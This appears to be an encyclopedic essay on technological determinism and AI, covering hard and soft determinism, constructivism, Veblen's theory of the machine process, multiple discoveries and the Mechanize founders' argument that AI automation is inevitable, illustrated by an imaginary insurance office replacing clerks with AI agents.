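# Technological determinism and artificial intelligence

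## What hard and soft technological determinism claim

Technological determinism is the family of views holding that technology develops largely by a logic of its own, and that work, politics and culture then adjust to it. Scholars usually trace the idea to the American economist Thorstein Veblen, but its best-known slogan is older. Karl Marx wrote in the 1840s that the hand-mill brings a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill one of industrial capitalists. Outside universities, people rarely use the term, but they express the idea in stock remarks that progress is inevitable, that nobody can un-invent a technology, or that people will simply have to adapt. Van de Poel cites such remarks in *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society* (2020) as signs that determinism is still very much alive.

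Artificial intelligence (AI) has renewed interest in technological determinism. According to Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), academic specialists hold that societies shape their technologies, while virtually every influential American who speaks about AI, including computer scientists, presents it as at some level out of control. This disagreement is partly about words, because "determinism" covers several claims of very different strength.

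An imaginary insurance company has 200 people in its back office who open claims, check them against policies and chase missing papers. The company buys AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer with little supervision, and within two years 170 of these workers have lost their jobs. There are several ways to explain what happened, and people use them to explain real events too.

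### Two claims under one name

In *Marx and the Machine*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1984) examined what technological determinism means while asking whether Marx was a determinist. He wrote that a determinist obviously believes technical change is the most important cause of social change. He called this the thesis that machines make history, after the title of Heilbroner (1967), *Do Machines Make History?*. But anyone who calls technology the "prime mover" of history must also believe that nothing social causes technical change, a second thesis that MacKenzie called the autonomy of technical change.

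In the insurance office example, someone could be sure of either thesis and doubt the other. According to the autonomy thesis, the capable agents the company bought would have arrived at roughly that date, with roughly those abilities, whatever governments, investors or researchers preferred. According to the thesis that machines make history, clerical departments shrink once such agents exist, which would explain what happened to the 170 people.

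MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999), in *Introductory essay*, accept much of the claim about society but reject the claim about technology. They illustrate the partial truth of the claim about society with the historian Lynn White's account of the stirrup. Stirrups let horse and rider fight as a single unit, whereas before, a rider who swung his sword too hard risked falling off. This way of fighting required armour, war horses and years of training, and White argues that feudal society arose to support the men who practised it. MacKenzie and Wajcman read the story as a parable. The stirrup may have "caused" feudalism among the Franks, but it had no such effect in England before the Norman Conquest. Explaining Frankish feudalism also requires the decline of European trade, which left land as the only reliable source of wealth, and the chance to seize land for knights.

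They object more strongly to the autonomy thesis. Thomas Edison's light bulb shows why, since the price of gas lighting shaped its design as much as physics did. Edison wanted to sell electric light for no more than gas lighting. Copper wire was one of his largest costs, and wires that carry less current need less copper. He inferred from Ohm's and Joule's laws that a filament with high electrical resistance would keep the current low and the light bright, and he began looking for a material only after that.

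Marx himself may belong in the same camp. MacKenzie argued that in *Capital*, where Marx discussed machinery at length, the social relations of the factory moulded the machines and not the other way round. (The hand-mill slogan is doubtful history in any case. Feudal lords seem to have tried to suppress hand-mills in favour of central water mills, from which they could extract dues more easily.)

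The opposite combination is less common in print but coherent. *Determining technology* (Swer, 2014) describes instrumentalists, who hold that technologies are neutral tools and that values enter only when people use them. An instrumentalist could also believe that discovery follows a single path set by nature. On that view, the agents were bound to come, but the insurer could have kept its staff and used the agents to settle claims in an hour instead of three weeks. Heilbroner also distinguished the discovery of a machine from its application. Hero of Alexandria built a steam engine in antiquity, long before anyone used one to run a mill.

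### Hard determinism, soft determinism and constructivism

Hard determinism is the view that technology follows its own course and fixes social outcomes whatever people choose. Soft determinism is the view that technology strongly pushes or limits society, but social choices still affect which outcome occurs. The standard source for this distinction is *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), a collection of thirteen essays by historians and other scholars, edited by Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx. Smith and Marx distinguish the two forms by where the power to bring about change lies. In the hard form, it lies in technological advance itself. In the soft form, as they put it, technology sits within a social, economic, political and cultural matrix, and an explanation has to cover the whole matrix.

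The philosopher William James introduced the terms "hard" and "soft" determinism in 1884, in a lecture on free will. Both kinds of determinist believed that causes settle every human action. Hard determinists accepted words like "fatality", while soft determinists still called people free, which James thought was an evasion. When Heilbroner borrowed "soft determinism" in 1967, he meant a weaker claim about causes, and that meaning has lasted.

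Heilbroner argued that a given technology needs a particular kind of workforce and a particular form of supervision. Steam-powered factories needed semi-skilled or unskilled operatives who worked in one place, on a strict timetable, under managers. He then qualified this claim. Engineers had credited the typewriter with bringing women into offices, but he quoted a reminder that Japan had women office workers with hardly any help from typewriters. He also thought that the Soviet Union, which had much the same machinery as the capitalist countries, showed that machinery did little to determine politics. He wrote that the computer might bring the latter-day capitalist or the commissar, but would certainly bring "the technician and the bureaucrat". Only the prediction about the bureaucrat looks doubtful now, because an AI agent can take over that kind of work.

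Some of the disagreement is about what "determine" means. MacKenzie, following the critic Raymond Williams, distinguished two meanings. An outside authority can determine a matter by deciding it, as a court does, which is where "determinism" gets its sense of powerlessness. To determine can also mean to set a limit, as in the determination of a lease. Hard determinists need the first meaning, but the second is enough for soft determinists, who can hold that technology sets limits that people act within and can push against.

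Social constructivism, at the other end, is the view that social groups, interests and meanings decide which technologies are built and in what form. In the social construction of technology model, as van de Poel summarises it, groups interpret the same artefact differently, each interpretation suggests a different path of development, and the path taken depends on whose interpretation prevails. Feenberg makes the political point in *Critical Constructivism* that if alternative designs exist, nobody can infer social consequences from "technology" as though it could develop in only one way. Some constructivists also deny that artefacts have any powers of their own. Brey (2005) illustrates their position with the contraceptive pill. On this account, the pill did not liberate anyone by itself, and people made it a force for social change by giving it that meaning and building it into their lives.

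Hard and soft determinists would describe the insurance office differently. A hard determinist would say the loss of the 170 jobs became inevitable once AI agents could do the work for less. On this view, if these directors had refused, their successors would have agreed, and the meetings, consultants and union letters affected only when the jobs were cut.

A soft determinist would concede that no insurer would keep paying two hundred people to copy figures between screens for another twenty years, but would argue that the company could have used the saving to shorten the working week, or let staff numbers fall as people retired. US Senator Bernie Sanders made a similar argument in an October 2025 video. Technology and Society reports that he feared some 100 million American jobs would be lost within ten years, and that he called for a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and for health insurance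 that does not depend on employment. The article treats his starting point as wholly deterministic. He fits better as a soft determinist in Smith and Marx's division, because he takes the arrival of AI as given but its consequences as open.

A constructivist starts earlier, by asking who decided that an agent should do a clerk's whole job instead of only the most tedious part. The directors saw a way to cut the wage bill, the supplier saw a product it could charge for by the claim, and the clerks perhaps saw relief from data entry. The directors' view prevailed because they were paying. The saving itself depends on social differences in pay. MacKenzie and Wajcman observe that because men are paid more than women, the economic threshold for replacing men's work with machines differs from the threshold for replacing women's. By that reasoning, a back office of badly paid women would adopt agents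 later than one of well-paid men, even if both could buy the same ones.

This account is persuasive about the form automation took but weaker about its timing. Van de Poel notes that the constructivist model does not treat technical feasibility as an independent factor. No agreement between directors and suppliers could have replaced that office's staff in 2015, when no software could do their work. Van de Poel prefers a third view, co-evolution, in which technology and society change together, neither fully determines the other, and some developments become very hard to alter for partly social reasons.

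### A device or a whole system

People in this debate also mean different things by "technology". Swer lists four senses: artefacts, large systems that include people as components, a body of knowledge, and a way of seeing the world in technical terms. The first two matter most here. In the insurance office, the artefact is the software. The sociotechnical system is the software together with the skills, firms, rules and habits that make it work. It includes the digitised records, the thirty remaining staff who handle disputed claims, the contract with the supplier, and the law that settles who pays when an agent wrongly refuses a widow's claim.

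Swer observes that instrumentalists tend to study artefacts and determinists to study systems, which partly explains why they reach different conclusions. A user directs a hammer, but it is much harder to say who directs an electricity grid. The definition of technology also changes what determinists have to prove. The claim that technology reshapes society is bold and often false if technology means the device alone, as the stirrup in England suggests. Defining technology as the whole system makes the claim easy to defend but much less interesting, because the system already contains managers, laws and markets, which few people doubt shape society.

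Leo Marx thought that ordinary grammar encourages the confusion. In a passage that The New Atlantis reprinted, his example was the textbook sentence in which the cotton-picking machine transforms the economy of the American South and sends black farm workers north. The sentence makes the machine the subject and leaves out the economic and political relations that drove the workers out. "AI replaced the claims department" has the same construction. The company's board replaced the department, using AI, and a determinist who claims that the board had no real alternative should have to argue for that.

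### Laws, norms and unintended consequences

The political scientist Bruce Bimber, writing in the Smith and Marx volume, distinguished three meanings of technological determinism. In the norm-based sense, a society comes to judge every proposal by efficiency and productivity, and stops debating its goals on any other terms. Technology then seems to run by itself because people have given up the standards by which they might have objected. In the law-based sense, which Bimber called nomological, the present state of technology and the laws of nature together allow only one future course of social change, regardless of human will. The unintended-consequences sense makes a weaker claim, that people do choose but their choices have effects they neither foresaw nor wanted.

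The insurer could be an example of any of these. Its directors may have considered only cost per claim. The outcome may have followed from laws that the directors could not change. Or the board may have wanted faster service and discovered two years later that it had no experienced clerks left to promote.

Bimber concluded that only the law-based sense deserves the name. Norms of efficiency are social practices, so the norm-based sense locates the cause in society, not in technology. Wars and tax reforms have unintended consequences just as machines do, and the fact that nobody could foresee an outcome is no special reason to think it was inevitable. Swer agrees that Bimber's definition is the clearest available but objects that hardly anyone has ever held the view it describes. The definition would also exclude most of the writers generally called determinists, who use the word in a looser,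 historical sense, in which technology shapes, limits or fixes social life without any claim that history could have run only one way. Swer's position is stronger, because a definition that almost no determinist satisfies makes determinism easy to refute and leaves the views people do hold unexamined.

The strict definition also raises the much older problem of causal determinism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines this as roughly the idea that earlier events and conditions, together with the laws of nature, necessitate every event. This idea gives technology no special place, so a causal determinist may think that religion, climate or the temperaments of kings did most to make the modern world. Conversely, a technological determinist can accept that atoms decay at random and that individuals have free will, and still hold that societies with steam engines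 end up with factories.

### Dafoe's continuum

Hard determinism in Bimber's sense has few defenders, yet the term "technological determinism" survives. For *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe examined how scholars use it in sixty references, the twenty that Google Scholar ranked highest for the phrase in each of three leading journals of science and technology studies. He concluded that it is mostly a critic's term, which scholars use to dismiss certain claims. His finding is a fair guide to the term's reputation in that field, but it is poor evidence that determinism is false, since constructivists did much to build the field.

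Dafoe still wanted to keep the term, but with a more useful meaning. He applied it to claims that put greater emphasis on the autonomy of technology and its tendency to shape society. This definition makes determinism a matter of degree, so views lie on a continuum from thoroughgoing constructivism to hard determinism, with most serious positions in between. Paragas and Lin, in *Organizing and reframing technological determinism*, likewise treat technological and social determinism as a continuum rather than a dichotomy. Dafoe also argued, as a practical reason for keeping the term, that people who understand how technology escapes control are better placed to control it, and that scholars who regard the whole topic as an error will not gain that understanding.

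Dafoe also proposed that determinists and constructivists can both be right, depending above all on the scale of analysis. Somebody who spends a year inside the insurance company will see arguments, rival suppliers and a pilot project that nearly failed, and will become a constructivist. Somebody who plots clerical employment across forty countries and thirty years may see a single falling curve. A constructivist can answer that people still make choices that are hidden at this scale, and that the smooth curve may only be the result of the same choice made many times. Dafoe therefore needed to explain why large-scale outcomes should converge whatever individuals decide, and his explanation was economic and military competition.

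### Testing for human control

On a continuum, the useful question is how much control people have, and answering it requires a test. People control a technological trajectory (the sequence, timing, form and use of technologies over time) if it would change were enough of them to want a different one and act on it. This test is counterfactual, so it applies whether or not anybody actually tries to change the trajectory. It is compatible with causal determinism because it leaves open what made people want what they want. It also allows for degrees of control, depending on how large a group would have to act. That group might be clerks in one town, a national parliament or all the world's governments together, and a trajectory that only the last of these could change is under human control in a weak sense.

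This test separates three situations that people conflate when they talk of inevitability. In one, nobody can change course, so AI agents would replace office staff no matter how many people objected or what they did about it. Only this situation would vindicate hard determinism.

In another, people could have changed the trajectory at any point, but nobody tried. A law requiring a human decision on every refused claim might have saved half the jobs, but no one proposed it, perhaps because everyone assumed the outcome was settled. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* warns that people who ought to be deciding how schools, clinics and workplaces use technology give up that duty because they see no sense in fighting the inevitable. Bimber's norm-based sense of determinism also applies here.

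In the last case, only a few people can change course. The insurer's board could have kept the staff, and the company that built the agents could have designed them to assist clerks. The clerks, acting alone, could do neither. To them the change seems as unavoidable as a force of nature, although other people decided on it. Dotson (2015) argues that belief in determinism benefits a narrow elite. Here, directors who say that technology left them no choice do not have to defend the choice they made. The remedy would be to redistribute power, which would not help if nobody could change course.

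The test has a weakness because, as Van de Poel points out, a society's values and expectations shift as its technology develops. If customers come to find human clerks intolerably slow after ten years of instant settlements, few of them will want the clerks back, and the condition "if enough people wanted another one" will never be met. Society would still formally have control, but a determinist may fairly reply that technology has shaped what people want. A society can keep the power to change course but lose the inclination, though this does not show that an attempt would fail. The quiet departure of 170 clerks is therefore weak evidence for hard determinism. The failure of a broad and determined campaign to keep them would be much stronger evidence.

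## Veblen and the origin of the idea

Thorstein Veblen (1857–1929), the American economist who coined the phrase "conspicuous consumption", explained in detail how technology might change what people believe and want. He argued that machine industry trains its workers to think in terms of measurable cause and effect, and that people who think this way gradually lose respect for institutions that rest on custom, including private property. Reference works often credit him, probably wrongly, with coining the term "technological determinism", and scholars disagree about whether he was a determinist.

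### The machine process

In *The Theory of Business Enterprise*, Veblen (1904) used "machine process" to mean the whole interlocking system of mechanical industry and the disciplined thinking it requires. Work could belong to this system even if it involved few machines. For example, a dairyman took part in it once he controlled the biological changes in his milk through a calculated routine instead of by rule of thumb.

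Each plant in the system takes materials from plants earlier in the sequence and supplies its product to others, so a stoppage at one steelworks soon disrupts factories that have never dealt with it. The parts also have to fit, because a craftsman must adjust any component of irregular size while everyone further along waits. Manufacturers therefore standardised their tools and materials, then their finished goods and, as far as they could, their workers, whose labour they bought by schedules of time and speed. Customers had to choose from a fixed range of sizes and plan their days around railway timetables.

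Veblen (1914), in *The instinct of workmanship, and the state of industrial arts*, described two changes in how people told the time. A sundial runs ahead of a clock that keeps a constant rate in some seasons and behind it in others. Machine industry required a steadier measure, so communities adopted mean solar time, which averages out the variation. The railways then required towns many miles apart to keep the same time, so standard time replaced local time. As a result, even people who had never entered a factory followed a schedule fitted to machines more than to the seasons.

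### From daily work to habits of thought

In *The Theory of Business Enterprise*, Veblen contrasted the craftsman, who uses his tools, with the factory worker, who takes part in a process whose movement controls his own. The factory worker still supervises the machine, which requires intelligence. Veblen rejected the common view that machine work dulls the mind. He thought it sharpens the mind in one direction only, because the worker has to reason in exact quantities and any error soon disrupts the work. He also thought that after years of this, the worker reasons the same way about everything else.

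The earlier worker had no such training. A potter might believe that clay had moods and still make good pots, because he could correct the clay by hand as he worked. An engineer who designs a boiler cannot reason like that. He has to know the pressure and the strength of the metal beforehand, because he cannot correct the boiler by hand while it runs.

Veblen put the point in a sentence that has become the stock quotation for his determinism: "The machine throws out anthropomorphic habits of thought." By "anthropomorphic" he meant explaining events by persons and their purposes. The Wikipedia article *Technological determinism* quotes the sentence to show that he saw technology as an autonomous force. Some accounts credit it to his 1921 book *The Engineers and the Price System*, but it appears on page 310 of the 1904 book, in the ninth chapter. (It is an odd sentence to have become famous,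 because it treats the machine as a person. In a footnote one page earlier, Veblen warned that a workman who personifies his machine is sure to go wrong.)

Veblen thought the machine process most strongly influenced the people who had to understand and guide it, such as skilled mechanics, engineers and scientists. Labourers who merely fed the machines learned to accept results they could not explain. Bankers and lawyers escaped most of the influence of the machine process, and soldiers and clergymen worked by still older conventions.

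The mechanism therefore depends on people doing the work. Veblen wrote in 1914 that the ideal machine is automatic, and that machine technology approaches perfection as it dispenses with manual labour. An insurance office that has replaced its clerks with AI agents has hardly anyone left to train in this way. Applying his theory there would mean relying on his broader claim that clocks, timetables and standard goods discipline the whole population, an influence he thought was less direct.

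### How new habits weaken old institutions

Veblen regarded property as a convention that exists because people recognise certain claims and settle disputes about them by law and precedent. People in business reason from such claims all day, which reinforces their belief that property is natural and right. Ownership makes no difference to a mechanic's daily work, since a boiler bursts at the same pressure whoever owns it. Veblen concluded that the two classes would find it increasingly hard to understand each other because they no longer argued from the same premises.

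Working conditions pushed mechanics in the same direction. Large-scale industry needed workers who could move to wherever the jobs were, which made it unwise for them to buy a house. Without a house to maintain and improve, they had little reason to save, and Veblen thought that in time they lost the instinct for ownership.

Trade unions were Veblen's main evidence. A union denies that an employer may run his business entirely as he likes, or that a worker may accept any terms he chooses. Courts in Britain and America had ruled against unions on these grounds, as violators of natural rights. Veblen observed a delay between the time business conditions made unions useful and the time unions spread. Workers first went through a period of machine industry, and only then did enough of them come to share the union outlook. This delay is the best evidence he offered that the machines had changed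 people's minds, because workers who were only calculating their advantage would have had no reason to wait.

Veblen saw socialism as the next step. It had spread among the general population only in the previous twenty-five years, mostly in industrial towns and among skilled mechanics. Farm labourers, many of them very poor, had shown almost no interest. He inferred that the dividing line was "not so much of possessions as of employments". He extended the argument to the father's authority, patriotism and religion, writing that men with mechanical training were in danger of "losing the point of view of sin". Science had also changed, with Darwin explaining species by cumulative change and leaving out the Creator, which Veblen thought came naturally to someone living in an industrial country.

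Veblen anticipated the obvious objection that workers joined unions because they were weak on their own and wanted better pay. He replied that the pressures of earning a living are the means by which machine industry changes people's thinking. This reply protects the theory but makes it harder to test. If self-interest and mental habit always push workers the same way, we cannot tell from what unions do which one is at work, and Veblen's case depends heavily on the delay.

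Veblen also conceded that matter-of-fact people tend to choose mechanical jobs, so part of the link between machinery and socialism comes from sorting, and machinery influences people less than it first appears. He saw no need to separate sorting from influence, since both connected socialism with industry. A determinist does need to separate them, because if sorting explains most of the link, machines have mostly brought existing sceptics together and made few other people sceptical.

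Later events did not support the prediction about socialism. The United States was already the world's largest manufacturer, yet its socialist movement was so weak that the German economist Werner Sombart published an essay in 1906 asking why. In 1917 a socialist revolution took place in Russia, where most people were peasants. Veblen's expectations about religion and deference have held up better, at least in Europe, although schooling, wealth and city life changed over the same period and could explain much of the decline of both.

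### Business resistance and the engineers

In his final chapter, Veblen argued that business depends on machine industry for its profits, but that machine industry erodes the belief in property on which business also depends. Owners who held back the machines would gradually ruin themselves, but if they let the machines spread freely, the principles that justified their position would soon lose their force.

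They did have ways to resist. Newspapers depended on advertising, so editors told readers what they wanted to believe and printed nothing that might hurt an advertiser. Schools increasingly taught whatever helped pupils earn an income. Veblen thought both influences were conservative but mild. He considered war a much stronger influence, because military life trains people in rank and obedience, and patriotic feeling distracts them from the unequal distribution of wealth. Business interests were already urging governments towards aggressive foreign policies for commercial reasons.

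Veblen expected this remedy to hurt business as well. A people trained for war would come to care more about national glory than about profits, and their rulers would sacrifice trade to it. Business would lose its dominance whichever side prevailed, but he called which side would prove stronger "something of a blind guess". He did give one reason why the machines might prevail. A country that lost its technology and science would also lose the material force it needed against its rivals.

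In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), Veblen argued that owners deliberately held back production to keep prices up, and that engineers could take over industry because only they understood how its parts fitted together. He thought that if they all stopped work, industry would stop too. *O que você diz de toda a minha falácia está errado* (Peters, 2017), a history of the term "technological determinism", describes engineers as Veblen's revolutionary vanguard, the role Marx had given the proletariat. The choice follows from Veblen's 1904 theory, which held that engineers were among the people machine industry trained most thoroughly. But he also thought engineers were docile and comfortable, and he ended the 1921 book by assuring owners that they had nothing to fear "just yet".

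### Invention as the mother of necessity

In 1914 Veblen described another way technology constrains people, one that does not depend on changing how they think. He reversed the proverb and wrote that "invention is the mother of necessity". He argued that an invention that speeds up work at any point soon becomes compulsory, whether or not it leaves people better off overall.

Veblen argued that once one competitor gains a technical advantage, the others have to adopt it "on pain of defeat". The typewriter, for example, made letters quicker to produce, so firms wrote more of them. Veblen judged that it had more than doubled the correspondence needed for a given amount of business and had quadrupled the cost, though he offered no figures. But he thought a firm that kept writing by hand would lose the confidence of the people it wrote to. He made similar points about telephones, advertising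 and weapons.

This argument does not depend on Veblen being right about habits of thought, because a merchant who detested typewriters would still have had to buy one. It explains why an invention spreads, but not why anyone made it. Veblen added that the pressure is greatest where people compete for profit or social standing, so much of the compulsion comes from the economic system. In a less competitive society, merchants who disliked typewriters might have been able to do without them.

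### Who coined the term

EBSCO's *Technological determinism* traces the term to Veblen, as do many other reference works. USC Annenberg's *Peters reevaluates "Technological Determinism" at Annenberg Research Seminar* (2011) reports that the media scholar John Durham Peters, in a talk at the University of Southern California that year, traced the term to the 1920s and 1930s and said that Veblen coined it.

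Peters's published essay gives a different history. It identifies the first text to use the term as *The New History and the Social Studies* (1925), by the Columbia University sociologist Harry Elmer Barnes. Barnes denied that he was defending a theory of scientific and technological determinism, which he attributed to Marx, and said that such a theory would oversimplify history. An earlier use may still turn up, but on this evidence the term "technological determinism" originated with a critic of the theory.

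Veblen's name became attached to the term a few years later. According to Peters, the sociologist Robert MacIver did most to establish it with his textbook *Society, Its Structure and Changes* (1932), in which he named Marx as the leading economic determinist and Veblen, who had died in 1929, as the leading technological one. Students who learned the term from that textbook understandably came to think Veblen had coined it.

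Veblen did help give the word "technology" its modern meaning. In nineteenth-century English, it usually meant the study of the practical arts, as in the name of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. German writers used a broader word, *Technik*, for the practical arts as a whole, especially those of engineers and modern industry. Schatzberg (2006) shows that Veblen found this concept in German social theory and brought its meanings into the English word "technology". Until the word had this sense, "technological determinism" could hardly have meant what it does today.

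### Marx, Ayres and Ogburn

Marx wrote his line about the hand-mill in *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), a polemic against the French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon. He wrote the book in French, and Peters considers the original subtler than the usual translation. In the French, the hand-mill "will give you" society with the feudal lord, which sounds more like a prediction than a law. Just before this line, Marx explained that when people acquire new productive forces, they change the way they produce and, in doing so, all their social relations.

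Marx and Veblen both thought that the way people work shapes what they believe, but Marx gave most weight to who owned the means of production and who had to work for the owners, while Veblen gave most weight to what people's work made them think about all day. In Marx's scheme, a poor farm labourer and a poor machinist have similar interests. In Veblen's, the machinist may have more in common with a well-paid engineer than with the labourer.

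Many writers who borrowed from Veblen simplified his ideas and made them more deterministic. Schatzberg gives the historian Charles Beard as an example from the late 1920s. The economist Clarence Ayres, who did most to carry Veblen's economics into the middle of the century, sharply distinguished technology, which accumulates, from "ceremonial" institutions, which preserve the past and obstruct technology. In *The Theory of Economic Progress* (1944), Ayres argued that inventions are new combinations of existing tools, so each new tool increases the number of possible inventions. In his account, technology drives its own growth much more than it does in Veblen's.

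In *Social Change* (1922), the sociologist William Ogburn developed a general theory of the conflict between machines and institutions. He used the term "cultural lag" for the delay before laws and customs catch up with a change in material conditions. Factory accidents were one of his main examples. Machinery injured large numbers of American workers in the late nineteenth century, but the law still required an injured worker to prove that the employer was at fault, and most states passed compensation laws only after 1910. Veblen had noticed the same kind of gap in 1914, when he wrote that ideas from the age of handicraft might still govern how courts and the public saw industry.

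Ogburn divided technical development into four stages, which LibreTexts' *Ogburn's Theory* lists as invention, accumulation, diffusion and adjustment. Lag arises during adjustment. The Wikipedia article calls his determinism radical, while *Ogburn's Theory* says his theory is far from perfectly aligned with technological determinism. The idea of lag assumes that institutions should adapt to technology, and that technology should seldom adapt to institutions. But it also implies that people can affect how long the delay lasts and how many workers are hurt in the meantime. For example, legislators in 1880 could have passed the laws of 1910.

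### Which determinist claim Veblen held

According to Peters's summary, MacIver objected that groups in the same surroundings differ, that societies with equally advanced technology have different cultures, that beliefs are partly independent of material conditions, and that every social order has rebels. Some of these objections don't apply to Veblen, whose theory predicts differences between mechanics and lawyers in the same town. The comparison between equally advanced societies does count against his theory, as the weakness of American socialism shows.

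Two more recent papers defend Veblen against the usual charge of determinism. *Thorstein Veblen's Line of Thought* (2020) blames his reputation partly on the Technocracy movement, which wanted engineers to run the American economy and which people linked with Veblen after his death. It argues that readings that start from this link hide his main result, an evolutionary and open-ended model of society. It also criticises his defenders for playing down technology to protect him from the charge. The link with Technocracy cannot fully explain his reputation, because MacIver's textbook appeared at about the time the movement first became widely known. In *Veblen on the machine process and technological change*, Latsis (2010) argues that Veblen survives the traditional criticisms but never fully worked out a social ontology, an account of what institutions, habits and technologies are and how they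 are related. This may be why Veblen was willing to discuss training and sorting without separating them.

In the preface to the 1914 book, Veblen wrote that technology is "fundamental and definitive", in the sense that it underlies and conditions the rest of a civilisation, but that other institutions also affect technology in turn. This position rules out the strict form of the autonomy thesis, and so do his historical explanations. He traced machine industry to the peace that Britain enjoyed while its neighbours on the Continent fought, and he thought that science had decayed in southern Europe when people there turned back to war, politics and religion.

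Veblen came nearer to the autonomy thesis when he wrote about his own time. In 1904 he argued that people who had learned to think in mechanical terms invented more machines, which then reinforced that way of thinking. He also thought that modern technology had drawn every country into a single system, so that none could stand apart as Britain once had. On this view, technology starts out dependent on social conditions and becomes less dependent on them as it spreads.

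Veblen held the other thesis, that machines make history, much more firmly, though with limits. He thought old traditions were too strong for machine industry to remake anyone completely, and in 1914 he added that human nature was also too strong. He took the growing demand for holidays as evidence that the machine age did not suit the people living in it. But he thought deliberate choice had very little influence. He dismissed charities, clubs and campaigns for clean politics as useless against the machine's influence unless they were also profitable. In this part of his argument, business did more than machinery to make reformers powerless.

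Veblen left the outcome open because he could not tell which of two large forces was stronger, and he did not expect ordinary people to decide between them. The open-endedness of his theory is therefore weak evidence that he believed in human control. He was a soft determinist about causes but pessimistic about people's ability to choose the outcome. He never argued that someone else would have invented the typewriter if its inventors had not. Ogburn later supported claims of that kind with a long list of inventions that several people had made independently.

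## Whether inventions come in a fixed order

The technology writer Kevin Kelly notes in *Progression of the Inevitable* that several people in England and America invented the typewriter at about the same time. If most inventions are like this, removing any one inventor changes little. Determinists add that each invention needs earlier ones, which would largely settle the order too. These two arguments are the main historical case for the autonomy thesis.

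### One avenue of advance

Heilbroner believed that technology follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". He thought a society cannot reach the steam-mill before the hand-mill, the hydroelectric plant before it has mastered steam, or nuclear power before electricity. He limited the claim to technologies of production and to societies that want to develop them.

He offered three pieces of evidence. People often make the same discovery at the same time, which he took to mean that discoveries occur along a frontier of knowledge rather than at random. Technology also makes few leaps. For example, nobody in 1700 tried to extract power from the atom. And he thought many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what technology will be able to do in 25 or even 50 years, although they could not give dates.

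Heilbroner thought this order came from limits on what people know and what they can make. Building a steam engine requires some knowledge of how steam behaves and the ability to cast large iron cylinders accurately. James Watt and Matthew Boulton had great trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder. Other industries also have to change to supply the parts. That takes specialised firms and a large stock of capital, which societies build up slowly.

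Heilbroner admitted that this was not proof, and that in hindsight it is easy to conclude that what happened had to happen. His own sequence is open to that objection. A hydroelectric plant needs a turbine and a generator, and neither contains a steam engine. A country with fast rivers and no coal might have gone from water wheels to turbines without a steam age, though it would still have needed good metalworking.

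Dependencies fix the order only within a single line of invention. Lens grinding has to precede the telescope, but the telescope does not have to wait for the printing press. If two lines have five steps each and neither needs the other, the ten inventions can come in 252 different orders without violating any dependency. Luke Drago makes a similar point about AI and computer security in *Technocalvinism*. He argues that nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields, so tools for attacking computers need not come before tools for defending them. Societies may care a great deal which they get first.

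Some of the links that did occur also look accidental. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* describes a project to put all major inventions on a timeline and show the connections between them. One connection runs from the revolver, which dates from the 1500s, to the movie camera. In the 1880s the scientist Étienne-Jules Marey photographed birds in flight with a gun-shaped camera that turned its photographic plate much as a revolver turns its cylinder. Film-makers needed some way to take pictures in quick succession, but the idea did not have to come from guns.

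The computer chip is the best example in support of Heilbroner's point about prediction. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and he later revised this to every two years. The historian Paul Ceruzzi argued in *Moore's Law and Technological Determinism* (2005) that this growth had continued for decades, little affected by politics or the economy, and that historians who reject determinism ought to take it seriously. Such steady growth is hard to explain as a series of bargains between social groups. But chipmakers also used Moore's rate as a target, so the growth partly reflects their planning. Moore's rate also describes only how many components fit on a chip, not what people would build with them.

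### Ideas that several people had

In 1922 Ogburn and the sociologist Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 multiple discoveries, cases in which two or more people independently made the same discovery or invention. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, for example, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection.

The sociologist Robert Merton developed the idea further, writing in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. Merton thought that both social needs and developments within a science could direct that attention. The condition about attention weakens the case for determinism, because his theory does not make discovery inevitable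 in a society that has the knowledge but no interest in the problem.

Most discoveries have only one recorded discoverer. In the historian John Hedley Brooke's summary, Merton held that other people would have made these discoveries too, but stopped once someone else's result appeared in print. His evidence was that scientists worry so much about being first, which would make little sense if nobody else could make the same discovery. This is plausible, but it means that both single and multiple discoveries support the theory, so a list of cases cannot test it.

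The lists also depend on how loosely their compilers describe an invention. Kelly credits the same photographic process to four people working independently: Louis Daguerre, Nicéphore Niépce, Hercule Florence and William Henry Fox Talbot. But Daguerre and Niépce were business partners, and Talbot's process was different. He made paper negatives from which he could print many copies, while each of Daguerre's metal plates was a unique picture. The four invented the same thing only if it is described broadly, as photography rather than as the daguerreotype.

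Timing is also a problem. Merton counted a discovery as a multiple even if the second person made it years after the first. *What's in a name?*, an article about a concept in biochemistry that scientists forgot and later rediscovered, objects that his theory does not explain gaps of years or decades. If a discovery becomes inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists, people should make it at about the same time. Gregor Mendel published his work on heredity in 1866, but other botanists reached similar results only around 1900. Cases like this support the claim that someone will eventually find an idea, but count against the claim that its date is fixed.

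### "The future of AI is already written"

In October 2025 three founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the entire economy, applied the argument from sequence to AI. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) claim that physical constraints and economic incentives have already largely fixed the course of civilisation. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can only delay. They conclude that AI agents able to do whole jobs will arrive whatever anyone prefers, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten them or wait for others to build them.

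The essay also appeals to competition and to failed bans, but its argument about sequence rests on two observations. The first is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design. The patent office recorded Bell's as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered how to produce aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it, which is still the standard method.

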